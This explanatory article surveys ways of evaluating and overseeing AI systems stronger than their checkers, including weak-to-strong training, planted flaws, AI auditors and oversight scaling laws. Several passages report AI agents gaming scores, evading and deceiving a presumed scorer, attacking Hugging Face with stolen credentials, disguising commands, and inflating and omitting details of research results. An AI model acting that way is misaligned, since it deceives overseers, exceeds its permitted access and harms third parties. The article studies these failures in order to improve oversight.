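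The same labels can guide training, so an evaluator who can only detect errors can still help improve a system. Yin and colleagues used these labels to score designs for AI agents, while a search program repeatedly changed the agents' instructions and sequence of steps to raise the score. The underlying model stayed the same. The new agents did better than several hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical questions.

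Yin and colleagues reported results from the better of two scoring methods for each search program, which may overstate performance. One used q directly and the other converted it to A. On the science questions, one search program's agent scored 47.2% with q and 42.4% with A. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to noise added by the conversion. But on the same questions, q and A always rank designs in the same order, so the difference may also be partly due to chance in the search.

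A larger limitation is that Yin and colleagues generated the "no" labels from the answer keys, so their experiments test the statistics but not whether real specialists can rule out options reliably. If specialists wrongly ruled out the correct answer in 2% of "no" labels, and their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, the estimated accuracy in the four-option example would fall from 70% to about 66%. Collecting more labels would not fix this. The method also needs a complete list of possible answers, which many open-ended tasks lack. Yin and colleagues suggest that some of these tasks can be recast to have one. For example, engineers looking for the source of a bug could each rule out their own component.

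### Training on imperfect labels

*Weak-to-strong supervision* trains a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, even though some of the labels are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it at OpenAI as a way to study how people might supervise superhuman systems. The small model plays the part of the person:

1. A small model trains on correct labels for a task, then labels new examples, making some mistakes.
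2. A large model trains on the small model's labels.
3. For comparison, another copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

where "student" is the performance of the large model trained on weak labels. If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, then

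PGR = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6

A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. The PGR doesn't show the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were only 64%, one extra percentage point for the student would raise the PGR by 0.25.

A student can do better than its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal from its earlier training on text. The weak labels may only need to show it which task to do. But the student can also learn the supervisor's mistakes, especially if they follow a simple pattern, as in Yue and Vance's experiment with capital cities. Burns and colleagues would expect a student trained on unlimited weak labels to imitate its supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of 0.

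In their experiments with models from the GPT-4 family, students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the two models were closer in size. Results were worst for predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, with a PGR of usually about 0.1. Reward models make this prediction in RLHF, so Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

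Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The change sometimes made results worse when the two models were similar in size. Using a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, helped on chess puzzles but did little for language tasks and nothing for preferences.

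When the gap between the models was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 0.15, but finding that moment required correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, also identifies the supervisor's quality and too much training on its labels as the main limits.

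### AI agents search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to raise the PGR. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The test included examples from the same collections as the training data and from different ones.

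The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. The agents did not have the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. A second group of agents, given no starting suggestions, soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, but still reached almost three times the researchers' PGR.

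The agents' lead is very large, but the comparison does not show how they would do against people under equal conditions. The agents worked for many more hours in total and could invent new methods, while the researchers were adapting old ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they chose methods partly by their test scores. The 0.97 may therefore overestimate how well the method would do on new examples of the same kind.

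One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used a consistency check. A model that prefers answer A to answer B should still prefer A when their order is reversed. The method gave more weight to weak labels that agreed with patterns inside the student, then adjusted the student so that its preferences were confident and did not depend on the order. The adjustment needed no labels, and the added consistency helped bring out knowledge the student already had.

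Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, compared the supervisor's confidence with the student's predictions to estimate how likely each weak label was to be wrong. It then corrected the labels, trained the student on them, and used the improved student to correct the labels again.

#### Results on other tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues tried two of the best methods on the new tasks of judging whether mathematics answers and code were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was still about double that of the best human-tuned method. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's initial predictions, which were much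 less accurate for code.

An attempt to improve Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to Anthropic's summary, the attempt used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it used the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. They suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's opinions well enough, and they tried only a simple way of asking for them. So far, the experiment shows that agents can find methods that work very well for a particular pair of small models, but not that those methods improve a leading model.

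The agents also exploited the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some got high scores without learning from the weak supervisor. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others, and limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these results, which would have looked like progress to anyone who checked only the scores.

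In August 2026, Anthropic followed up by having agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect performance, depending on the behaviour. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outscored proposals from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, but Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

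Both experiments gave the agents a clear score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research without such a score is likely to contain systematic errors that nobody detects.

### Small models as stand-ins for people

Weak-to-strong experiments are useful only if a small model supervising a larger one resembles a person supervising a superhuman system. Burns and colleagues describe two differences that could make their results too optimistic.

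A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, because it has learned from so much human writing. A student trained on human labels might therefore learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a better one. The students in the experiments had no comparable training in imitating small models, and larger students were less likely to copy their supervisors' errors.

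The other is that people can already do most of the tasks in these experiments and have written about them online. The student may have seen similar questions with good answers, which would make its knowledge easier to draw out. There may be no such examples for superhuman knowledge. Burns and colleagues tested this with an image model that had never seen category labels, using an older and weaker image model as its supervisor. The student still did much better than the supervisor, so examples of the task are not always necessary, at least for sorting pictures, which people already do well.

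People may also have to label unfamiliar material, where they make more mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) raises this concern, and *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confident but wrong labels do much more damage in such cases.

In other respects, the experiments may understate how well people could supervise stronger models. The small models could only supply labels, but a person can run tests, ask a critic for help, consult specialists or decline to label an example. Burns and colleagues expected weak-to-strong training to work alongside methods that improve the labels themselves. They also suggested a closer comparison, with children of about eight or nine supervising the strongest models.

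Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, both to measure the student and to train the ceiling model. Anthropic's agents received a PGR for every idea they submitted, but developers cannot calculate one for work that nobody can judge. They would have to choose a method on tasks with known answers and hope that it also worked on the others. The agents' second method did well on chat and mathematics but made the student worse on code, a failure the researchers could measure only because they had correct labels for the code.

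## Measuring the failures that oversight misses

A reviewer who reports 50 flaws in a program may have found almost all of them or only a tenth, and the reports alone cannot show which. To estimate what the reviewer missed, an evaluator needs information the reviewer lacked, such as an expert's answer, a list of deliberately planted flaws, or a second reviewer's findings.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, in which people who know less than a model about a task try to supervise it, and people who know more than the model check the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get good medical advice from a model, and doctors would then grade the advice. The doctors can't help before that, because evaluators of a superhuman system will have no such experts to ask.

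Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into an experimental design and tried it on two sets of questions: MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, which has questions about long texts that participants had too little time to read properly. The participants could chat with an unreliable AI assistant and had to decide for themselves what to believe. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. Bowman and colleagues call chatting a trivial baseline, so more elaborate methods should be able to beat it. But these questions had short answers that the researchers could look up, and the result may not carry over to long pieces of work.

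Sandwiching also depends on the experts being right. If doctors and laypeople share a false belief, the doctors will approve advice that repeats it, and the supervision will look better than it is.

Suitable tasks are becoming harder to find as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once a model outperforms the experts, evaluators can only extrapolate from tasks on which the experts still did better.

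### Planted flaws

Evaluators can create ground truth by adding flaws to the work, as OpenAI did to train and test CriticGPT. Suppose an evaluator plants 20 flaws in a program, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real flaws. The reviewers' recall on the planted flaws is 75%. If their recall on real flaws is the same, the program had 30 / 0.75 = 40 real flaws, and the reviewers missed 10.

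With only 20 planted flaws, the 75% has a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%, so the program may have had from 33 to 59 real flaws. Planting more flaws narrows this range, but it does not correct the estimate if planted flaws are easier to find than real ones. If the reviewers find only half of the real flaws, the program had 60, and 30 remain.

Someone also has to think of each flaw before planting it. A company that plants known kinds of security hole learns how well its reviewers find those kinds, but not how well they would find a kind that nobody there has imagined. No tester would have known to plant the ring attack on KataGo before an adversary program discovered it.

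Bodkin and colleagues describe two proposals by Chan and colleagues (2026) for testing oversight inside AI companies. In *oversight red-teaming*, a company directs an AI system to subvert the company's research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its usual oversight catches this. In an *oversight effectiveness retrospective*, the company examines how much human and automated review each known defect had received and how long it went unnoticed. Retrospectives can reveal kinds of failure that nobody imagined, but only after someone has noticed an example.

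Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes getting ground truth from code. For example, to test whether a model sandbags (hides its abilities), a program could give it the same tasks with and without a "safety eval" label and compare the quality of its answers. Steinhardt wants to train an oversight model on the results of many such programs, and argues that these data can never be wrong because they record what the programs actually returned. But the data could still be wrong about sandbagging, because an AI judge rates the answers in this example and the check would miss any sandbagging that the judge cannot detect.

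### Comparing two reviewers

Two reviewers can estimate how many flaws they have both missed without planting any. Suppose they read the same program separately. One finds 40 real flaws and the other 30, with 20 in common. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 distinct flaws.

The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40 flaws, or half. If the second reviewer found half of all the flaws too, the 30 flaws on that list are half of the total:

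total ≈ (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

About 10 flaws therefore remain unseen. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Even when the method's assumptions hold, the estimate is typically off by about 5 flaws with these numbers, so the reviewers could easily have missed 5 or 15.

The main assumption is that each reviewer is as likely to find a flaw the other found as one the other missed. This is usually false, because some flaws are obvious and others are subtle. Suppose a program has 50 obvious flaws and 50 subtle ones, and each reviewer finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each will find about 45 flaws, with 32 or 33 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 62. Together the reviewers will have found 57 or 58 flaws and will expect about five more, but more than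 40 remain.

Flaws that neither reviewer can see do not affect the estimate. The program in the first example could contain another 1,000 of them and the estimate would still be 60. This makes the method especially risky with two copies of one AI model. If each copy finds 40 flaws and they have 38 in common, the formula gives a total of 42, but the large overlap may only mean that the copies miss the same flaws.

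The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer specialises in security and the other in tax rules, their lists will hardly overlap even if each finds everything in their own field. False reports also inflate the total, so an evaluator should confirm each reported flaw before counting it.

### Using an imperfect auditor to measure a rate

An evaluator may care more about how often failures happen than about catching every one. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on records of agents' work that human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour. When set to wrongly flag 5% of the innocent records, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors cannot yet feasibly catch nearly every case but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

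To make such an estimate, the evaluator has to correct for the auditor's errors. If b is the share of records that are bad, an auditor with these error rates for sandbagging will flag

0.80 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b)

of all records. Suppose that it flags 800 of 10,000, or 8%. Then

b = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04

and about 400 records are bad. The auditor caught 320 of them, missed 80, and raised 480 false alarms. The evaluator now knows roughly how many cases the auditor missed, though not which ones.

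This works only if the auditor's recall is the same in real use as it was in the test. Researchers planted most of the sandbagging in the test by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instruction from the record. If the auditor catches only 40% of the sandbagging that arises by itself, the same 800 flags imply about 860 bad records, and the auditor missed more than 500 of them.

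### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Recall can also fall when a stronger model arrives. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two players' ratings differ by d points, the weaker player's chance of winning is

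1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A gap of 400 points gives the weaker player 1 chance in 11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues assumed that a model's skill at an oversight game stays flat while the model is too weak to play properly, then rises in a straight line with its general ability, and flattens again once the model has mastered the game. They fitted such curves to four games: Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify hidden killers; Backdoor Code, in which one model hides a malicious flaw in a program and another looks for it; a debate; and a simulated conflict called Wargames.

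They also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. The table gives their estimated success rates when the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

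The rates fall further as the gap grows. A judge who picked one of two sides at random would be right half the time, so the result for debate is less impressive than it looks. All four numbers come from fitted curves and a mathematical model of the chain. They are therefore stronger evidence that oversight can weaken quickly than they are of how often it would fail in a real company.

Adding steps to a chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer an advantage worth 300 points. Against a system 400 points stronger, the overseer plays as if it were only 100 points weaker and wins 36% of the time. With one model in between, each overseer faces a gap of 200 points, plays as if it were 100 points stronger, and wins 64% of the time. Both win about 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64). With three models in between, each overseer wins 76% of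 the time, but all four win only 33% of the time.

### Flaws that appear late and work that hides them

Some flaws have no visible effect until long after the review. For example, a mistake in AI research can end up in a trained model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to detect the mistake there and would have to retrain the model to remove it.

Such delays can mislead a company that studies its past defects. Suppose that each year's code contains 100 serious flaws and that the company finds half of the remaining ones each year. It will have found 75 flaws in code written two years ago and 50 in code written one year ago. The company might conclude that its reviews had improved by a third when nothing had changed. It can avoid this mistake by comparing code at the same age, but it then has to wait to learn anything about its newest code.

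Reviewers also miss more errors when training has shaped the work to convince them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained models on reading questions and programming problems, without telling them to mislead anyone. The training made people more likely to approve the models' answers but did not make the answers more correct. People with 3 to 10 minutes per answer were more likely to accept wrong answers after the training, by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

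Those models are old, but later methods have the same weakness. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI tried to alter the records they expected a reviewer to read. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which they had to break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness.

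METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart then found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI never used a scorer that read transcripts.

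About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained commands that an agent had disguised as other commands. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. METR saw no sign that an agent had erased evidence of its actions on a larger scale, though it notes that sufficiently good tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

Two METR staff members, including Cotra, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and could not read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked for patterns and picked out passages for people to inspect. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

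METR calls these AI analysts "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to notice some of the errors, and they expect that others remain. The analysts reduced the volume of material to review, but they still produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings.

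The analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to check, replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. Both reports were too lenient, but an evaluator who compared them would have found that they roughly agreed.

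GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis but could not rule this out. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

Readers can trust some of METR's findings more than others. When an analyst quotes a message in which agents plan an attack, a person can look up the message. A claim that something did not happen, such as successful large-scale tampering, depends much more on how well the analysts searched.

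### Testing AI-run research

The agents in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment could use a score to check whether their ideas worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts undetected errors in research without such a score, where the researcher has to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it and interpret the results.

Review can concentrate subtle mistakes in the papers it accepts. Suppose 100 papers have an obvious mistake and 100 have a subtle one, and reviewers reject 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. They will accept 100 papers, 90 of them with subtle mistakes. Training the research agents on these verdicts could make subtle mistakes more common. Several papers by copies of one model may also repeat the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

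Two tests in 2026 dealt with the missing score by using problems that people had already worked on. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one, in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method that human researchers had developed and neither model had seen. In that method, the model being trained learns from its own earlier mistakes.

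After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good one, and their working notes show they knew this would inflate their scores.

Repeating runs can inflate a score because the best of several noisy results is usually well above the average. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's report did not mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye say the reports were not directly untrue but left out that the methods did little, were not new, or both. Epoch AI had to check every result.

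Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better, but still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without crediting any earlier work. A reader who did not know the original paper could have mistaken this for a discovery.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave questions from two unpublished papers to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to run the model, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

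The agents did all the engineering without human help and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tested a few ways to detect when a model's data had changed, found that none worked, and concluded that the model's internal workings held no useful signal, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs, so poor judgment was enough to produce bad research.

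AI reviewers had noticed many of the same weaknesses. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review system never recommended acceptance. But it listed the most damaging problems among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. When a more lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports.

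The experiment cannot show whether these AI reviews would be a useful filter for weak research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Testing the same system on papers that experts had accepted would help settle this.

The study covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because ordinary peer review has worse ones. In the NeurIPS experiment with two committees, the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

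In both tests, the judges knew the question unusually well or had a better answer to compare the work with. Evaluators will not have this advantage when AI systems work on problems that nobody has solved, unless they can test the result directly.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether the people responsible for AI-run research understand it. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. They study it and then question the people responsible in a meeting like an oral exam, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The people being questioned may use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers.

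The auditors ask how the work is designed, how the software behaves and why the team made its main decisions. At least one person has to understand each important aspect in depth. The team also has to understand the results well, but it does not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do that. The auditors want to know what people understood when they approved the work, so they give little notice and watch for rehearsed answers.

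If a team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the failure. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases.

Because the main concern is a general loss of understanding, a sample of projects can be enough to detect it. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance, so Bodkin and colleagues suggest also choosing projects that show signs of little human review. If a company passes all 17 audits, its failure rate could still be as high as about 16%, at the 95% confidence level used in the 3/n rule.

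The proposal responds to a change in how companies work. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request. They also cite an experiment in which using AI to learn a new programming library made developers understand it less well.

Nobody has yet shown that comprehension audits make AI research safer. A team can understand its work well and still be wrong, particularly if the auditors share its assumptions. The audits are better suited to work that people could understand but have stopped reading. If the work is beyond human understanding, the team will fail the audit however hard it studies, and the company will have to give up either the work or the rule that teams must pass.

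### Yudkowsky and Irving on much stronger systems

Researchers disagree about whether any oversight method can work once AI systems are far more capable than people. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to build superhuman AI, discussed the question with Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of the oversight method called debate. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that current human institutions, or anything close to them, probably cannot align superhuman systems. Irving signaled with a raised hand that he strongly disagreed.

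Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* argues against relying on human checks because a system much more intelligent than its evaluators will consider possibilities that they cannot. They will therefore be unable to foresee all the consequences of its plans, and they cannot learn from a mistake that kills them. If this is right, a method's record on weaker systems is poor evidence that it will work on stronger ones, because the failure that matters most may first occur when nobody can correct it.

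Irving answers the first part of this argument with debate, in which another AI system of similar ability helps evaluators find the flaws. Obfuscated arguments could still defeat this method.

Irving is not confident that current plans will succeed either, and told 80,000 Hours that a combination of methods could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. Today, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and can correct its mistakes. Irving expects a major shift when models surpass human ability and increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Resolution, the research organisation Irving co-founded, is pursuing several neglected approaches to the problem.

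Experiments so far do little to settle the disagreement. Irving has written that studies of scalable oversight since obfuscated arguments were discovered have been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect the problem. He wants more debates with human participants and question sets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, so that a method prone to this failure would probably show it.

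## Showing that a system performs better than any human

A system that beats an average professional may still fall short of the best one, so showing that it performs better than any human requires comparing it with the best humans. Someone also has to recognise the better performance. The strongest evidence is a result that a weak checker can confirm completely, followed by outcomes in the world and then cases with known answers. Expert opinion is the weakest because it depends most on what the judge can see.

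### Factorisations and formal proofs

RSA-260 is a 260-digit number from a list of challenge numbers that a security company began publishing in 1991. Each is the product of two large primes, and the challenge is to find them. Eric Lu was the first to factor RSA-260, on September 3, 2026. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) gives the larger factor in full.

Anyone can check the result by dividing RSA-260 by that factor, which takes a laptop a tiny fraction of a second. If the remainder is zero, the factor is correct. Finding the factor was far harder. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that a number of this size offers 74 bits of security, so factoring it takes about as much work as trying 2⁷⁴ keys, or about 19 billion trillion.

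Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896. (As Cook points out, the names are confusing because some count digits and others bits. RSA-260 has 862 bits and RSA-896 has 896.) According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), both men used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics chips in idle machines.

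An evaluator can confirm both results by division, without trusting the agents or reading their code. But this check does not show how much the AI contributed. The factorisations broke a record that had stood since 2020, with the help of human-written software and a lot of hardware. They do not show that a team of human experts with the same machines would have failed.

A theorem can have a certificate too, in the form of a formal proof. Here is a simplified proof that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even:

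1. a is even, so a = 2m for some whole number m.
2. b is even, so b = 2n for some whole number n.
3. Therefore a + b = 2m + 2n.
4. 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
5. a + b is therefore twice a whole number, which is the definition of even.

A proof checker compares each step with a fixed list of rules. One rule allows a word to be replaced with its definition, as in steps 1 and 2, and another allows equal things to be substituted for each other, as in step 3. If any step fits no rule, the checker rejects the proof.

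In Lean, a widely used proof system, a small program called the kernel does this checking. Other software, including an AI system, can suggest any number of steps, but every step must pass the kernel. A mistake by the AI therefore wastes time but doesn't get a false theorem accepted. A bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through, but the kernel is short enough for experts to study closely and for others to write independent versions.

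In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents solved this famous prize problem in 88 hours. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blowup can happen with no outside force. It also has a computer-checkable version, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

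A checker can accept both proofs, but it can't determine which of the two theorems the reader wanted. Someone has to read the formal statement to see whether it allows a force. Small slips in that statement matter. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the formal version leaves out "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ disproves it, and the kernel would correctly accept a disproof of the wrong statement.

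People also have to read the definitions that the statement uses and check that the proof adds no assumptions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. This checking is harder outside mathematics, since a formal proof that an invoicing program is correct requires an exact description of what the company wants.

Formal proofs don't settle who deserves credit either. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The theorem is equally certain whoever is right, but if Buckmaster is, the agents went less far beyond what people had already done.

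### Proofs that few people understand

Mathematicians can be certain that a proof is correct and still be unsure why the theorem is true. A proof checker confirms each step separately, so it does not need the idea that connects them. Mathematicians want that idea because it may help with other problems.

Experts had to work hard to understand OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson writes that Moshkovitz probably now understands the proof as well as anyone. Her talk explaining it to other researchers lasts two hours.

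First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) scores correctness and clarity separately. In October, five AI systems tried ten unpublished research problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages. About 30 experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, for a total cost of $36. But First Proof (2026) reports that the systems' explanations were generally weak. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten had adequate citations.

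People had solved all ten problems, so this test cannot show that a system surpasses the best mathematicians. Because each system had only 24 hours, the test can show that a system is fast and cheap to run.

Conferences now have to deal with correct papers that their own authors may not understand. For the 2026 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, the *Experimental Program* offered authors a check for errors before they submitted, using a tool based on Google's Gemini. But in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the committee for the next edition says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

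Under the experimental 2027 rules, nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Each paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. In November 2026, the public list had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in earlier years.

The video is similar to the comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose, but takes less work. It shows that an author can present the work, but the author can rehearse it, and nobody can interrupt with a question. Putting names on a public list may do more, because it gives authors a reason not to submit papers they can't defend.

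### Scoring forecasts

Most useful work has no certificate, but sometimes an evaluator can wait and see what happens. If a system forecasts an election or a company's sales, the evaluator doesn't have to follow its reasoning. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, fᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first two happen. The score is

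(0.1² + 0.3² + 0.2²) / 3 ≈ 0.047

ForecastBench is a test that compares AI systems with people. As of October 2025, *superforecasters* (people with outstanding forecasting records) scored 0.081 on it and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, according to *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

Forecasters cannot improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

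p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term comes from luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is smallest when f equals p, so a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability.

The formula also shows why comparisons need so many questions. Suppose events have a 50% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 50% while another always says 55%. The second forecaster's score is worse by only 0.0025 on average, but on any single question the two scores differ by about 0.05 in either direction. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,600 independent questions.

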